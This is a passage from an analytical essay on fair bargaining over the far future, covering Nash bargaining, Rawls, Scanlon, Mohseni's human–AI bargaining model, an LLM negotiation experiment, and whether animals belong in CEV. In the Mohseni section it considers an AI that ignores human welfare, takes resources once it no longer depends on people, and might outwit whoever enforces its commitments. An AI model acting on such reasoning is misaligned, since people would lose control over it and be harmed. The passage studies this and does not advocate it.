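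Someone else pointed out that countries don't hold referendums on whether to fire nuclear weapons. Habryka answered that a nuclear attack leaves no time for a vote, while choosing an AI's values should be less rushed. The critic replied that countries don't vote on their nuclear policies in peacetime either. Getting a referendum usually takes an unusual amount of organised pressure on whoever is in charge.

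The premise that powerful people would accept such a large loss of influence is the hardest to defend. Suppose the stronger of two sides has an 80 percent chance of winning a fight that would destroy 20 percent of the resources at stake. If both sides value resources linearly, fighting is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 percent of the total to the stronger side, so it would refuse an equal split. If the fight would destroy 90 percent, fighting would be worth only 8 percent to the stronger side, and it would accept half. But the weaker side would expect only 2 percent from a fight and would also accept much less than half, so a more destructive fight makes both sides more willing to agree without making an equal split more likely.

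An equal share might still satisfy many powerful people. Billions of galaxies may be within reach, so an equal division among everyone alive could give each person something like a galaxy. That would appeal to people who wanted long and comfortable lives, but not to those who wanted to control as many galaxies as possible. Forethought adds that a smaller share could satisfy people if they bargained before they became very rich and started to want ever more resources.

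The opponent's view therefore seems more plausible as a forecast. Equal weight could still be a useful demand. One commenter argued that everyone else should unite around it as the obvious alternative, because powerful people will try to skew the decision. If every group insisted on its own addition, such as extra weight for the dead or for God, they would have no common position and the powerful would win by default.

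It is also unclear whether ordinary people would hear about the negotiations before the decisions were final. One commenter guessed that they would not. Another replied that AI companies were already deciding how their models should behave, probably by much the same process that they would use for the most powerful ones, and that outsiders could follow and criticise these decisions.

### Whether a compromise among unequal parties could turn out well

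In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and the philosopher Will MacAskill consider how good the future might be if power stays unequal. They suppose that only some people, perhaps as few as one in a million, come to hold the correct moral view and want to devote most of their resources to it, while everyone else follows self-interest or other ideals. If the best futures are a narrow target, Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely way to reach one is for this minority to trade with the rest. Superintelligent advisers could help by finding deals that people would miss and writing contracts that nobody could break.

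The minority might also start in a better position than its share of the population would imply. Most people care little about what happens in other galaxies, so the minority would mainly compete with others who want more resources however much they already have. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists would be ten times as common in that group as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were such an altruist, altruists would make up about 1 percent of the competitors.

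This could fail if power becomes concentrated. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds the right view and 20 people control everything. If those 20 were a random sample, the chance that any of them held the right view would be only 2 percent. Rulers are not a random sample, and the people who fight hardest for power may be less likely to hold that view. The example supports spreading power among many people with different views, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the same amount.

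The majority could also ban what the minority values most, as in the galaxy case. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill compares this to the laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries. For someone who values only pleasure, these laws might ban the best things money can buy.

Threats could do even more damage. People with the correct view might be less willing to threaten others, and so lose most of their resources to those who do. If people carry out their threats, they could ruin a good future with even a small share of resources, because producing harm may take far fewer resources than producing good. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable.

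MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. The possibility of trade helped raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 percent, though he calls the risk of suffering on a vast scale a big caveat. These figures are personal guesses, and they depend on there being a correct moral view, or at least an ideal version of one's own, by which to judge the result.

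### When one side stops needing the other

Some people hope that humans and AI will always gain from cooperating, because AI will continue to depend on human work and institutions. Biologists call a relationship that benefits both partners mutualism. Mohseni uses a bargaining model to ask how long such a relationship could last as AI becomes more capable.

In the model, humanity and the AI population divide one unit of resources. If people get a share x, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s measures how much they can achieve with a given amount of resources. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 0.632. AI raises s by making people more productive. If s rises to 5, they need only 20 percent of the resources to be as well off as before.

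The AI's output is its capability, κ, times its share of the resources, as long as people get enough to keep supplying labour and infrastructure. Below that threshold, the AI produces only a fraction θ as much. θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can't produce anything without people to 1 if it doesn't need them.

Without an agreement, people may end up worse off than before AI, because the AI could fight them or outbid them for land and energy. The table shows what people would get under the asymmetric Nash solution if s is 5, the threshold is 10 percent of the resources, and failed talks would halve people's old payoff. The AI doesn't care about people and loses nothing from conflict itself.

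| AI's independence, θ | People's share with equal weights | People's share if the AI has nearly all the weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 10% |
| 1 | no agreement | no agreement |

At an independence of 0.7, the AI would gain from any deal that left people between 10 and 30 percent of the resources. A deal that left them 25 percent would make both sides better off than either would be without the other. But the equal-weight bargain gives people only 17 percent, less than the 20 percent they need, because their fallback is so poor. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining weight, people fall below their old standard of living even when the AI depends on them completely.

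If the AI doesn't care about people, a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be alone only if θ is less than 1 minus the threshold or the share people need to be as well off as before, whichever is larger. In this example, θ has to be below 0.8. The AI's capability doesn't affect this limit, because greater capability raises output with and without human help by the same proportion.

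Once the AI is fully independent, any resources it leaves to people are a loss to it. Mohseni compares this to the fate of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People could still get a tolerable deal if they were able to harm the AI. In the example, they would need to be able to destroy more than 20 percent of what it could produce. If the damage they could do stayed the same while its output grew, their bargaining power would fade.

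Otherwise people would depend on the AI caring about them. Mohseni measures this with a number α from 0 to 1, the weight the AI gives to people's payoff as opposed to its own output. For a fully independent AI, α must be at least

κx_h/(κx_h + b_H),

where x_h is the share people need and b_H is their payoff before AI. With x_h at 0.2, the minimum is 0.76 if κ is 10 and 0.997 if κ is 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units, and the minimum needn't rise if people become more productive just as quickly. If s rose from 5 to 500 while κ rose from 10 to 1,000, it would stay at 0.76.

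The model assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. Mohseni accepts that this might not happen if new jobs for people keep appearing. An independent AI might also leave people alone, and they would then keep what they had before. The result for a fully independent AI follows almost directly from assuming that it doesn't care about people and wants the same resources they do. The more surprising result is that people can lose out earlier, while the AI still needs them and both sides are better off with a deal than without one.

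The same reasoning applies if AI remains a tool, because the other party is then whoever controls it. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group controls something the AI depends on. Even if no one cares about its welfare, this group stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent. Everyone else needs a high degree of care much sooner to stay better off. Leaving control of AI chips in human hands might therefore protect the people who control the chips and do little for anyone else.

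### The case for letting power count

A deal that ignores power may not last long enough to help anybody. In a fight that destroys 20 percent of what is at stake, the stronger side might expect to get 64 percent and the weaker side 16. If they avoid the fight and split the saved 20 percent equally, they get 74 and 26. The weaker side might reasonably call this unfair, but it gets more than it could expect if it insisted on half and had to fight.

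The United Nations made a similar compromise. Its Charter lets each of the Security Council's five permanent members veto its most important decisions. Many smaller countries objected when the Charter was negotiated in San Francisco, but the great powers would not join without the veto. The arrangement has lasted for 80 years, and none of the five has left. It has also preserved much of the balance of power of 1945. India, for example, has more people than any other country but no permanent seat.

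People who expect a deal to favour the powerful have a reason to gain more power before the talks. If the stronger side raised its chance of winning from 80 to 90 percent, its share of the deal would rise from 74 to 82 percent, so it would be worth spending up to 8 percent of everything at stake on weapons or faster AI development. The weaker side would have a similar reason to match it. An equal-weight rule would remove this incentive, but only if everyone trusted the rule before they started competing for power. That may be the best argument for Habryka's position.

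Power-weighted deals can also break down when power shifts. A side that is growing stronger can't easily promise to keep today's terms once it can demand better ones. In Mohseni's model, people may therefore stop the development of more capable AI even when both sides could gain from continuing. The AI could avoid this by committing to a future division, but it might later outwit whoever enforced the commitment. Mohseni thinks such a commitment is most likely to work if people arrange it while they still have leverage. A side that expects to lose influence may therefore do better to settle early, even on terms that already favour the other side.

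## Whether an imagined agreement makes an outcome fair

A weak party can have good reason to accept a deal that is unfair to it. People who favour an equal-weight bargain usually claim that its outcome would be fair, even though nobody ever negotiated it. Their argument has three premises:

1. An outcome is fair to people if they would all accept it under fair conditions.
2. Some particular set of conditions is fair, such as equal weights, full information and no threats.
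3. Under those conditions, everyone would accept this outcome.

### Whether it matters what people would have accepted

John Rawls made the best-known modern argument of this kind in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or beliefs, and called this the original position.

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagines owning a painting that he would have sold for $100 on Monday because he didn't know what it was worth, then discovering on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, people who knew nothing about themselves might agree to share the galaxies equally, but someone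 who turns out to control a powerful AI company could object that he never made that agreement.

People sometimes appeal to what others would have accepted. Suppose two poker players discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other, who is about to win, refuses. The first might say that the second would have agreed before the game to throw in any hand dealt from a short deck. Dworkin thinks this only draws attention to the real argument, which is that throwing the hand in is so obviously fair that only someone with a winning hand would object.

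He allows one kind of exception. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, it matters whether the man would consent to a transfusion if he were awake. The doctor is trying to find out what this man wants in his actual situation, whereas Rawls's argument relies on what people would want in a very different one.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts that imagined consent doesn't bind anyone. If a stranger weeds someone's garden and then demands $25 because the owner would have agreed to pay it, the owner owes nothing. But Stark points out that most moral rules don't depend on consent. The rule against torture, for example, applies even to people who haven't agreed to it. If well-informed, rational people would choose a rule, that can show that everyone has a reason to follow it, but not that anyone may force them to.

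Stark also denies that the agreement only illustrates some other argument. People who count equally have very different moral views, so a principle for all of them must be one that each has reason to accept. If a principle is right because suitably described people would choose it, their choice is an essential part of the argument for it.

This saves a weaker version of the first premise, but the proposals for the far future need more. An AI that carried out an imagined bargain would divide up the galaxies whether or not people liked the result, so it would be more like the stranger collecting his $25 than a moral adviser. Stark says enforcement needs a separate justification. Rawls, for example, relies on a natural duty to support just institutions. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that hardly anyone can choose which state to live under, so the closest thing to voluntary membership is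 for everyone to have sufficient reason to accept the system. That fits the far future fairly well, since people born in distant galaxies won't have chosen how their ancestors divided the galaxies. But Nagel's argument supports making an unavoidable decision in the most acceptable way, and doesn't show that people have consented to it.

### What would make the conditions fair

Four philosophers and economists have given influential accounts of how the imagined parties should decide.

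| Account | What the parties know | How they decide | What they accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gauthier | who they are and what they have | each bargains for as much as possible | the agreement that makes the smallest proportional gain as large as possible |
| Harsanyi | that they have an equal chance of being anyone | each maximises expected utility | the highest average utility |
| Rawls | neither who they are nor the odds of being anyone | each protects against the worst position | equal basic liberties, and inequalities only if they benefit the worst off |
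| Scanlon | who they are | each looks for principles that others could also accept | principles that nobody could reasonably reject |

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from self-interest. His bargaining rule gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when there are two parties. He also argues that it is rational to be someone who keeps such agreements, because others will cooperate only with people they expect to keep them. This would give even selfish people a reason to take part. Critics doubt that people can recognise each other's dispositions well enough for this to work.

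Because Gauthier's parties know their positions, they can use their bargaining power. Rawls had already objected to this use of bargaining power in Richard Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). Braithwaite imagined two neighbours, Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, who can hear each other through the wall. Each would most like to play alone. Luke's worst outcome is both of them playing at once, which Matthew would prefer to silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear if they don't agree, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings out of every 43.

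Rawls replied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. If Matthew played the drums and didn't care whether Luke played the violin at the same time, the same reasoning would let Matthew play whenever he liked. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka 2025) quotes a later book in which Rawls wrote that fair conditions "must eliminate the bargaining advantages" that build up over a society's history.

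The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) gives utilities for the example.

| | Both play | Neither plays | Luke plays alone | Matthew plays alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luke | 0 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Matthew | 1/9 | 0 | 2/9 | 1 |

Suppose Luke plays alone on a fraction t of the evenings and Matthew plays alone on the rest. If both would play every evening without a deal, Luke gains (1 + t)/2 from the deal and Matthew gains (8 − 7t)/9. The Nash solution maximizes the product of these gains, so t = 1/14 and Luke plays on only one evening in 14. If both would stay silent without a deal, the gains are 1/3 + t/2 and 1 − 7t/9, and t rises to 13/42.

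| Rule | Luke's evenings if both would play without a deal | Luke's evenings if neither would |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | 7% | 31% |
| Gauthier | 36% | 44% |

The men's tastes are the same in both columns, and under both rules Luke does worse when the fallback is noise. Gauthier does limit the use of power by requiring the parties, before bargaining starts, to give up what they gained by making others worse off than those others would have been in their absence. This would stop anyone from bargaining with stolen property. How the requirement applies to Luke and Matthew is less clear, since each man's playing spoils the other's evening. It also lets people keep any advantage they owe to talent or luck.

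A veil of ignorance removes these advantages, because nobody can exploit a position they don't know they have. But it doesn't settle what people would choose. Suppose 100 people have to pick one of two futures without knowing who they will be. In the first, 99 people have a life worth 100 and one person has a life worth 10. In the second, everyone has a life worth 80. In Harsanyi's version of the veil, each person has an equal chance of being anyone. The first future then has an expected value of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 10 = 99.1, compared with 80 for the second, so people would choose the first.

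Rawls doesn't let the parties assume equal odds. They are choosing the terms of their whole lives and can't change their minds later, so he thinks they would make the worst position as good as possible. If the numbers measured the things he cared about, such as income and opportunities, the parties would choose the second future. Binmore (2007) compares the veil of ignorance to a lottery over social positions, where abandoning the worst off looks less attractive because anyone might end up among them.

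In *Bargaining and fairness*, Binmore traces the habit of judging fairness from behind a veil of ignorance to food-sharing, in which animals in effect insure one another against hunger. That might explain why the veil seems fair to people, but a habit that evolved for sharing food may be a poor guide to dividing galaxies.

Harsanyi objected that nobody could live by Rawls's rule, since it would mean refusing every small risk of a terrible loss. The rule also forbids lowering one person from 80 to 79 to raise everyone else from 80 to 1 million. Rawls answered that the rule wasn't meant for such abstract possibilities, because in real societies the prospects of the rich and the poor are closely linked. This answer is less convincing for the far future, where one group could gain galaxies while another gained almost nothing.

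Dworkin objects that the veil of ignorance, besides excluding unfair proposals, changes what is in people's interest, so that they choose cautiously when they might otherwise have taken a chance. He would have found the argument stronger if people knew all about themselves and the theorist simply ruled out obviously unfair principles.

T. M. Scanlon's approach is closer to that. He holds that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. In his best-known example, equipment has fallen on a man in a television station and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Adding up everyone's utility could favour leaving him there if enough people were watching. Scanlon instead compares the man's complaint with each viewer's separately,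 and no viewer's complaint is nearly as strong.

But people can disagree about what is reasonable. Someone who loves wilderness might reject a plan to settle every galaxy, while someone who wants as many happy lives as possible might reject a plan to leave any of them empty. Deciding which of them is being unreasonable already requires a view about what they owe each other.

Stark notes that Rawls and Scanlon include moral ideas in their conditions for agreement, while Gauthier starts only from rational self-interest. Defenders of the second premise must either leave morality out, which lets the stronger party keep its advantage, or include moral assumptions such as equal weights, which means settling much of what is fair before anyone agrees to anything.

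Rawls accepted this. He thought the conditions should express convictions that people already hold, or could come to hold after reflection, and that imagining an agreement helps to work out what follows from them. On this view, someone who already believes in equal standing can use an equal-weight bargain to work out what that belief implies, but the bargain gives someone like Dennis, who thought fairness meant that he should own the world, no reason to adopt the belief.

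### Whether everyone would accept the same outcome

The third premise depends on what "accept" means. The ecologists and animal welfarists, for example, would both prefer many different outcomes to a race. If accepting an outcome means preferring it to the fallback, both sides would accept all of these, so the argument would count them all as fair and give no reason to pick one. If it means choosing that outcome over every other, the argument still needs to explain why all the parties would choose the same one.

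Bargaining theory doesn't clearly explain why an imagined agreement would make an outcome fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no bargaining solution is clearly best, because each lacks some property that people might want in a fair one. Models of the bargaining process don't settle the matter either. The most influential ones, such as Rubinstein's, give a definite answer only when two parties divide something that can be split into pieces of any size, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. A bargain among everyone alive would have about 8 billion parties.

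The philosopher Brian Skyrms has studied how people might come to expect the same division without reasoning their way to it. In one of his models, people meet in pairs and each claims a third, a half or two thirds of a prize. If their claims add up to more than the whole prize, neither person gets anything. Claims that do well become more common.

Suppose a sixth of the population claims a third, a third claims half and the remaining half claims two thirds. The average payoffs are

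- 1/3 for people who claim a third, since they always get it,
- 1/2 × (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/4 for people who claim half, and
- 2/3 × 1/6 = 1/9 for people who claim two thirds.

The largest claim does worst because it succeeds only against the smallest, so it becomes rarer. Once fewer than a third of people make it, claiming half yields more on average than claiming a third, and eventually everyone claims half. In the encyclopedia's 200 runs of the simulation from random starting points, most populations end up with everyone claiming half. All of them do if people are somewhat more likely to meet others who make the same claim.

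This shows how an equal split could become the obvious choice for people in identical positions. It is less informative about parties with different fallbacks, or about people who value different things and so disagree about what an equal split is. A custom can also spread because it avoids conflict, even if it isn't fair.

A veil of ignorance avoids the problem by making the parties identical, so one person could choose for all of them. But then there is no bargaining, and the answer depends on how that person should treat risk, which Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about.

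### Whether an extrapolated self can speak for the person

Coherent extrapolated volition is based on what people would want if they knew more, whereas Rawls asks what they would agree to if they knew less. It therefore avoids the problem with the painting, where the imagined seller knew less than the real owner. If someone's extrapolated self differs from them only in knowing which box contains a diamond, its choice is good evidence of what they want. An AI that acted on that choice would be in much the same position as the doctor with the unconscious patient.

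The comparison weakens as the changes get larger. Suppose a devout woman wants one planet set aside for her religion. Her extrapolated self has thought for the equivalent of 1,000 years, lost its faith and traded the planet for something else. It may be wiser than she is, but she would reject the trade if she knew about it. Stark makes a similar point about surgery. A patient may have an excellent reason to have an operation, but it isn't voluntary if doctors operate against her will.

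A defender could reply that the woman wants a planet for her religion only because she thinks the religion is true, so the trade respects what she cares about most. That may be right, but if she could follow the reasoning that changed her extrapolated self's mind, the AI could explain it and ask her. If she couldn't, she would have to take the AI's word that the extrapolated self was still hers. The problem is worst for people whose views would change most, because they have the least reason to recognise the result as their own and would lose the most if the AI is wrong.

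### Fair procedures, fair results and legitimate decisions

Even a convincing argument that an outcome is fair may leave open who has the right to bring it about. A procedure is fair if it gives everyone a proper chance to influence the decision. A result is fair if people get what they have a claim to. A decision is legitimate, in the everyday sense, if whoever makes it has the right to make and enforce it. (Stark calls a principle legitimate if it is justified, and treats the right to enforce it as a separate question.)

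Suppose two equally deserving groups of settlers want the same 100 star systems. If they freely agree to toss a coin for all 100, the procedure is fair and the decision is legitimate, but many people would think it unfair for one group to get nothing. If the owner of a powerful AI gives each group 50 without consulting either, the result is fair, but he had no right to decide. If the groups appoint a judge who listens to only one side and then awards 50 each, the decision is arguably legitimate and the result is fair, but the procedure is unfair.

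Rawls thought that sometimes only a fair procedure can make a result fair. If people gamble on fair terms, for example, there is no other standard for how much each should win. But he added that people have to actually carry out the procedure. Nobody may take $100 from a gambler just because he could have lost it in a fair bet. An imagined agreement can therefore only model a fair procedure, as Stark acknowledges. An AI that worked out the result of a fair bargain might still find a fair result, but it wouldn't have given anyone a say.

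### Asking language models to simulate the negotiation

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI making everyday decisions should ideally do what everyone affected would agree to. Working this out takes a lot of time and resources, so the AI should often rely on shortcuts, such as following a familiar rule. They suggest measuring how good an agreement is by multiplying everyone's gains together, which gives the Nash product. The AI would then choose the decision method with the highest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the time and resources it uses.

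This formula's result depends on the scale chosen for each person's utility, a problem the Nash solution avoids. Doubling one person's scale doubles the product of the gains but leaves the cost unchanged. An arbitrary choice of units could therefore determine whether the AI simulates a negotiation or just follows a rule.

In the experiment, Levine and colleagues used written instructions rather than the formula. They gave these to four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The 240 main test cases were about AI assistants that could help someone by breaking a rule. In one, an assistant can rescue a project by opening an old work email in the private archive of a colleague, Chloe, who is travelling and can't be reached. Success would bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and give everyone, including Chloe, two years of job security.

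Each model tried four approaches:

- giving a yes or no answer without further guidance,
- finding the most obvious rules and applying them,
- simulating a negotiation, and
- choosing between rules and a negotiation, depending on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

For the negotiation, the model had to list everyone involved and the possible actions, work out what the parties would agree to, and make a recommendation. It had to assume that the parties were all present, with perfect information and unlimited time. It also had to treat whatever they agreed on as the moral answer and ignore any earlier ideas about rights or virtue.

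The researchers compared each model's answers with their own and counted the tokens, or pieces of text, it produced. The correct answer was always to obey the rule in the 120 easy cases, where breaking it would do serious harm for a small benefit, and always to break it in the 120 hard cases, where doing so would cause little harm and benefit everyone. Simulated negotiation was almost perfect on both sets but used the most tokens. Applying rules used few tokens and worked well on the easy cases but often failed on the hard ones. Letting the model choose a method was a compromise between token use and accuracy, and seemed to help o4-mini, the smallest model, the most.

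These results show that the models could follow the instructions and recognise when everyone in a story would benefit. They don't show that the answers were morally right, because the researchers marked them by mutual benefit, the standard the negotiation prompt had given the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had also helped to write the cases.

The results show even less about consent. DeepSeek R1 concluded that Chloe would probably let the assistant open the email, since she would share the benefits and it contained nothing sensitive. But the story had already described her as wanting the project to succeed and said she might feel a moment's surprise at most. A real colleague might care much more about her privacy. The experiment didn't include real stakeholders. The researchers could have asked people in similar positions what they would accept and compared their answers with the models' predictions.

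One of the cases they used to develop the prompts shows another problem. A rich stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace one flower in his neighbour's flowerbed with a plastic one while the neighbour is away. The researchers' correct answer is that Hank may do it, because the neighbour would agree. The neighbour presumably would if he got a share of the money. But the story lets Hank spend it however he likes, so the neighbour may end up with only a plastic flower. An imagined agreement can therefore seem to justify an action even if nobody has to provide what would have made the other person agree.

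An accurate simulation could still be useful when nobody can reach the person affected, as with Dworkin's unconscious patient. If the assistant could phone Chloe, it would have much less justification for guessing. Levine and colleagues themselves think actual bargaining matters most in new situations where many parties need a definite agreement. Dividing up the far future would be such a situation, but many of the parties can't take part.

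## Animals as parties to the bargain

Animals can't propose a division of the galaxies, reject one or threaten to break off the talks. If claims on the future come from what the parties would agree to, animals seem to have no claims of their own.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts this result. In *Contractualism and Animals*, a chapter of his book *The Animals Issue* (1992), he treats morality as the rules that rational agents would agree on for how they treat one another. He assumes for simplicity that no animal is a rational agent. The agents choose rules in their own interest, so they have no reason to give rights to anyone else.

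Carruthers considers letting some of the people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance speak for animals, as a lawyer might represent a dog in a dispute over its dead owner's will. He objects that nobody behind the veil has any moral beliefs yet, so these representatives would have no reason to accept less than equal standing for animals, a result he thinks is too extreme. He adds that if animals could have representatives, so could plants, mountains and old buildings. His main objection is that the proposal is circular, because only someone who already believed that animals matter would appoint people to speak for them.

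The comparison with mountains is weak because a mountain has no point of view from which things can go well or badly. The charge of circularity is more serious, but it applies to human parties too, because Rawls built the equal standing of persons into his conditions for agreement.

### Putting species behind the veil

Other philosophers have argued that the parties shouldn't know their species. Donald VanDeVeer sketched a version for all sentient creatures in *Of Beasts, Persons, and the Original Position* (1979). Rawls doesn't let the parties know how clever they will be, and VanDeVeer saw no better reason to let them know that they will be capable of moral reasoning at all. Barry, in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, also thinks the method could cover all sentient beings. Their representatives would negotiate without knowing which species they belonged to, so they would be unlikely to approve of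 battery cages, since they might turn out to be hens.

Rowlands (1997), in *Contractarianism and Animal Rights*, similarly argues that nobody deserves to be born rational, any more than they deserve to be born rich, so the veil of ignorance should hide both. *Is there a Rawlsian Argument for Animal Rights?* replies that Rawls never committed himself to the principle of equality behind this argument. That may be right about Rawls, but people can still accept the principle.

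Carruthers answers an earlier proposal of this kind by the philosopher Tom Regan. Carruthers grants that people could ignore their species when choosing rules, just as they can ignore their sex. But he thinks contractualism is attractive because it explains where morality comes from and why people care about it. He argues that people needed rules to live together, and that a wish to justify themselves to one another helped their ancestors survive. He thinks neither explanation would work if the rules gave animals equal standing. His account might explain how people came to have a morality, but they can still ask whether it is fair to leave out everyone who can't cooperate.

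His view also has trouble with babies and people with severe dementia, who aren't rational agents either. Carruthers gives them full rights for two indirect reasons. There is no sharp line between a baby and an adult, so a rule that protected only rational agents would invite people to exclude others too. Parents also care so much about their children that they couldn't live with a rule that gave children no rights. A man trapped in a mine may destroy your Mercedes if it blocks the only way out and he would otherwise have to wait five days, but no parent would accept his killing a child for the same reason.

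These arguments protect babies because of what might otherwise happen to other people. A superintelligence that could measure rationality exactly and that nobody could corrupt would have much less reason to worry about where to draw the line. Carruthers's case for excluding animals might then exclude some people too.

### Three ways to protect animals

Even people who agree that animals matter can disagree about how a bargain should protect them. The choice affects who bears the cost.

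| Arrangement | Who pays for protecting animals | What happens if most people don't care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Animals count only through people | people who care about them | it depends on what the others would charge |
| Animals are parties | every other party, by getting a smaller share | animals still get a share, if people allow such a bargain |
| Protections come before the bargain | anyone who wanted to do what the rules forbid | somebody has to impose the rules on the majority |

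### Leaving it to human concern

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) uses the first arrangement. Arbital gives Yudkowsky's three reasons for not adding even mammals to the extrapolation base:

- People might be wrong to think that mammals matter. If they are right, their extrapolated volitions will protect mammals anyway, whereas including mammals from the start could make a mistake permanent.
- Extrapolated animals might want terrible things. They could outvote people and choose to become god-emperors ruling over other, suffering animals.
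- Some people may not care about animals. Those who do can use some of their own influence to protect them, which avoids a fight over who rules the world.

Yudkowsky notices that the first two reasons would also let the AI's builders leave out the rest of humanity. The builders might be wrong to think that strangers matter, and strangers might also want terrible things. He therefore relies mostly on the need to avoid a fight, and animals don't fund the project, decide whether it goes ahead or get angry about being left out.

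People who care about animals may think it would be fairer to build in the protection from the start, but other people may disagree. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers have no special reason to side with either group.

The amount that people who care about animals would have to give up could vary a great deal. Suppose they are 1 percent of the population, everyone has an equal share of the future, and everyone values resources linearly. If each of the others would give up farmed meat in return for 0.1 percent more resources, compensating them all would take about a tenth of what the minority has. If they each wanted 1 percent more, it would take 99 percent of what the minority has. Yudkowsky expects that most people would gain little from hurting animals. This seems plausible for meat, but people who want to fill other planets with wild nature might ask for much more.

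Oliver Habryka defended leaving animals out in the comments on *Moral Alignment*, a post arguing that AI should be a positive force for all sentient beings. He thought including them confused morality with game theory. In his view, the extrapolation base, the group whose volitions are extrapolated, depends on whom the builders have to cooperate with, and nobody has to cooperate with hens. He argued that if people care about hens, their own extrapolated volitions will reflect that.

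One commenter thought this was about as silly as including only Americans and hoping they would care about foreigners. Habryka replied to another critic that the question of how to treat animals is difficult and can wait until people are much wiser. The critic answered that it might be too late by then. Once an AI follows humanity's volition, other beings can count in their own right only if humanity decides to let them.

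Habryka is probably right about whom the builders will need to satisfy, but his test gives odd results when used to decide who should be included. He thinks powerful AI systems might qualify if people had to cooperate with them. An uncontacted tribe, however, would seem to fail the test as clearly as the hens do. Yudkowsky includes such tribes because ignoring them would be wrong, so even his version of CEV doesn't rest entirely on the need to coordinate.

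Protecting animals only because people care about them can also leave some suffering out. Carruthers says that people's feelings about animals might justify a ban on beating a dog in the street, just as their feelings about a beautiful old building might justify stopping its owner from knocking it down. But he thinks this gives no protection to animals in factory farms, because anyone who is upset can avoid thinking about them. He also imagines Astrid, an astronaut who leaves Earth forever with a cat and the *Mona Lisa*. He thinks she does nothing wrong if she gets bored and uses the painting as a dartboard. Using the cat the same way would clearly be wrong, even though nobody else will ever know.

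In the future, distant galaxies could be as far from public view as Astrid's rocket. A bargain can do better than Carruthers's argument in such cases, because people's preferences about things they never see can count in it. An animal welfarist on Earth could give something up in exchange for better treatment of animals in another galaxy. But the cat still has no protection if nobody in the bargain cares about it.

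### Giving animals their own place

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The AI would do what all sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. This group would include future beings once they existed.

Moret compares ordinary CEV with two narrower proposals. One would extrapolate only the values of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, and the other only the values of men. The chief executive might turn out to care about everyone after enough thought, but it would be reckless for everyone else to rely on that. Moret thinks animals have even less reason to rely on people. Humans tend to care most about those who are similar to them, and they already cause enormous suffering to farm animals for taste. If men treated women as people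 now treat farm animals, extrapolating only men's values would look even more dangerous.

Moret is particularly worried about animal suffering on an astronomical scale. People might spread wildlife to other planets because they find nature beautiful, or microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft might start an evolutionary process that eventually produces animals that suffer. Wild animals would keep breeding and suffering without human involvement, whereas people in the same position would try to escape or take control. It would also be harder to tell whether animals were suffering than whether people were. Under ordinary coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), only human concern could prevent this suffering. If the animals were parties to the bargain, their own wishes would count too, and Moret thinks this would make it almost impossible for the AI to cause or allow such suffering.

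That goes too far, because being a party doesn't guarantee a good deal. A party with a terrible fallback, like the people threatened with hell, may accept an outcome only slightly less terrible. Still, the comparison with the chief executive gives a good reason not to depend entirely on someone else's concern.

Yudkowsky worried about wrongly including beings that don't matter, but Moret thinks a non-negligible chance that a being is sentient is enough to include it, because it might otherwise come to harm. Others might object that including animals is undemocratic, since most people would vote against it. Moret replies that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say, animals should too. He accepts that including only living humans is simpler, but points out that including only one person would be simpler still.

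The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected that CEV would in effect replace people with enhanced versions of themselves. Moret replies that the AI would enhance only its models of their minds, and he says the same about animals.

But he isn't certain that anyone should try his proposal. An AI meant to care about every sentient being might create huge numbers of new minds and misjudge their suffering. A programming error might reverse its goal. If other decision-makers strongly preferred a bargain among humans, pushing to include animals could also cause a backlash that left them worse off.

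A commenter on *Moral Alignment* worried that an AI might care so much about shrimp that it got rid of humanity. Another replied that this wouldn't be good for all sentient beings, since people don't want to die. Either could be right, depending on the rule the AI follows. An AI that maximised total wellbeing might replace people with shrimp, but one that followed a bargain couldn't leave people worse off than they would be without a deal.

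### Fixing protections in advance

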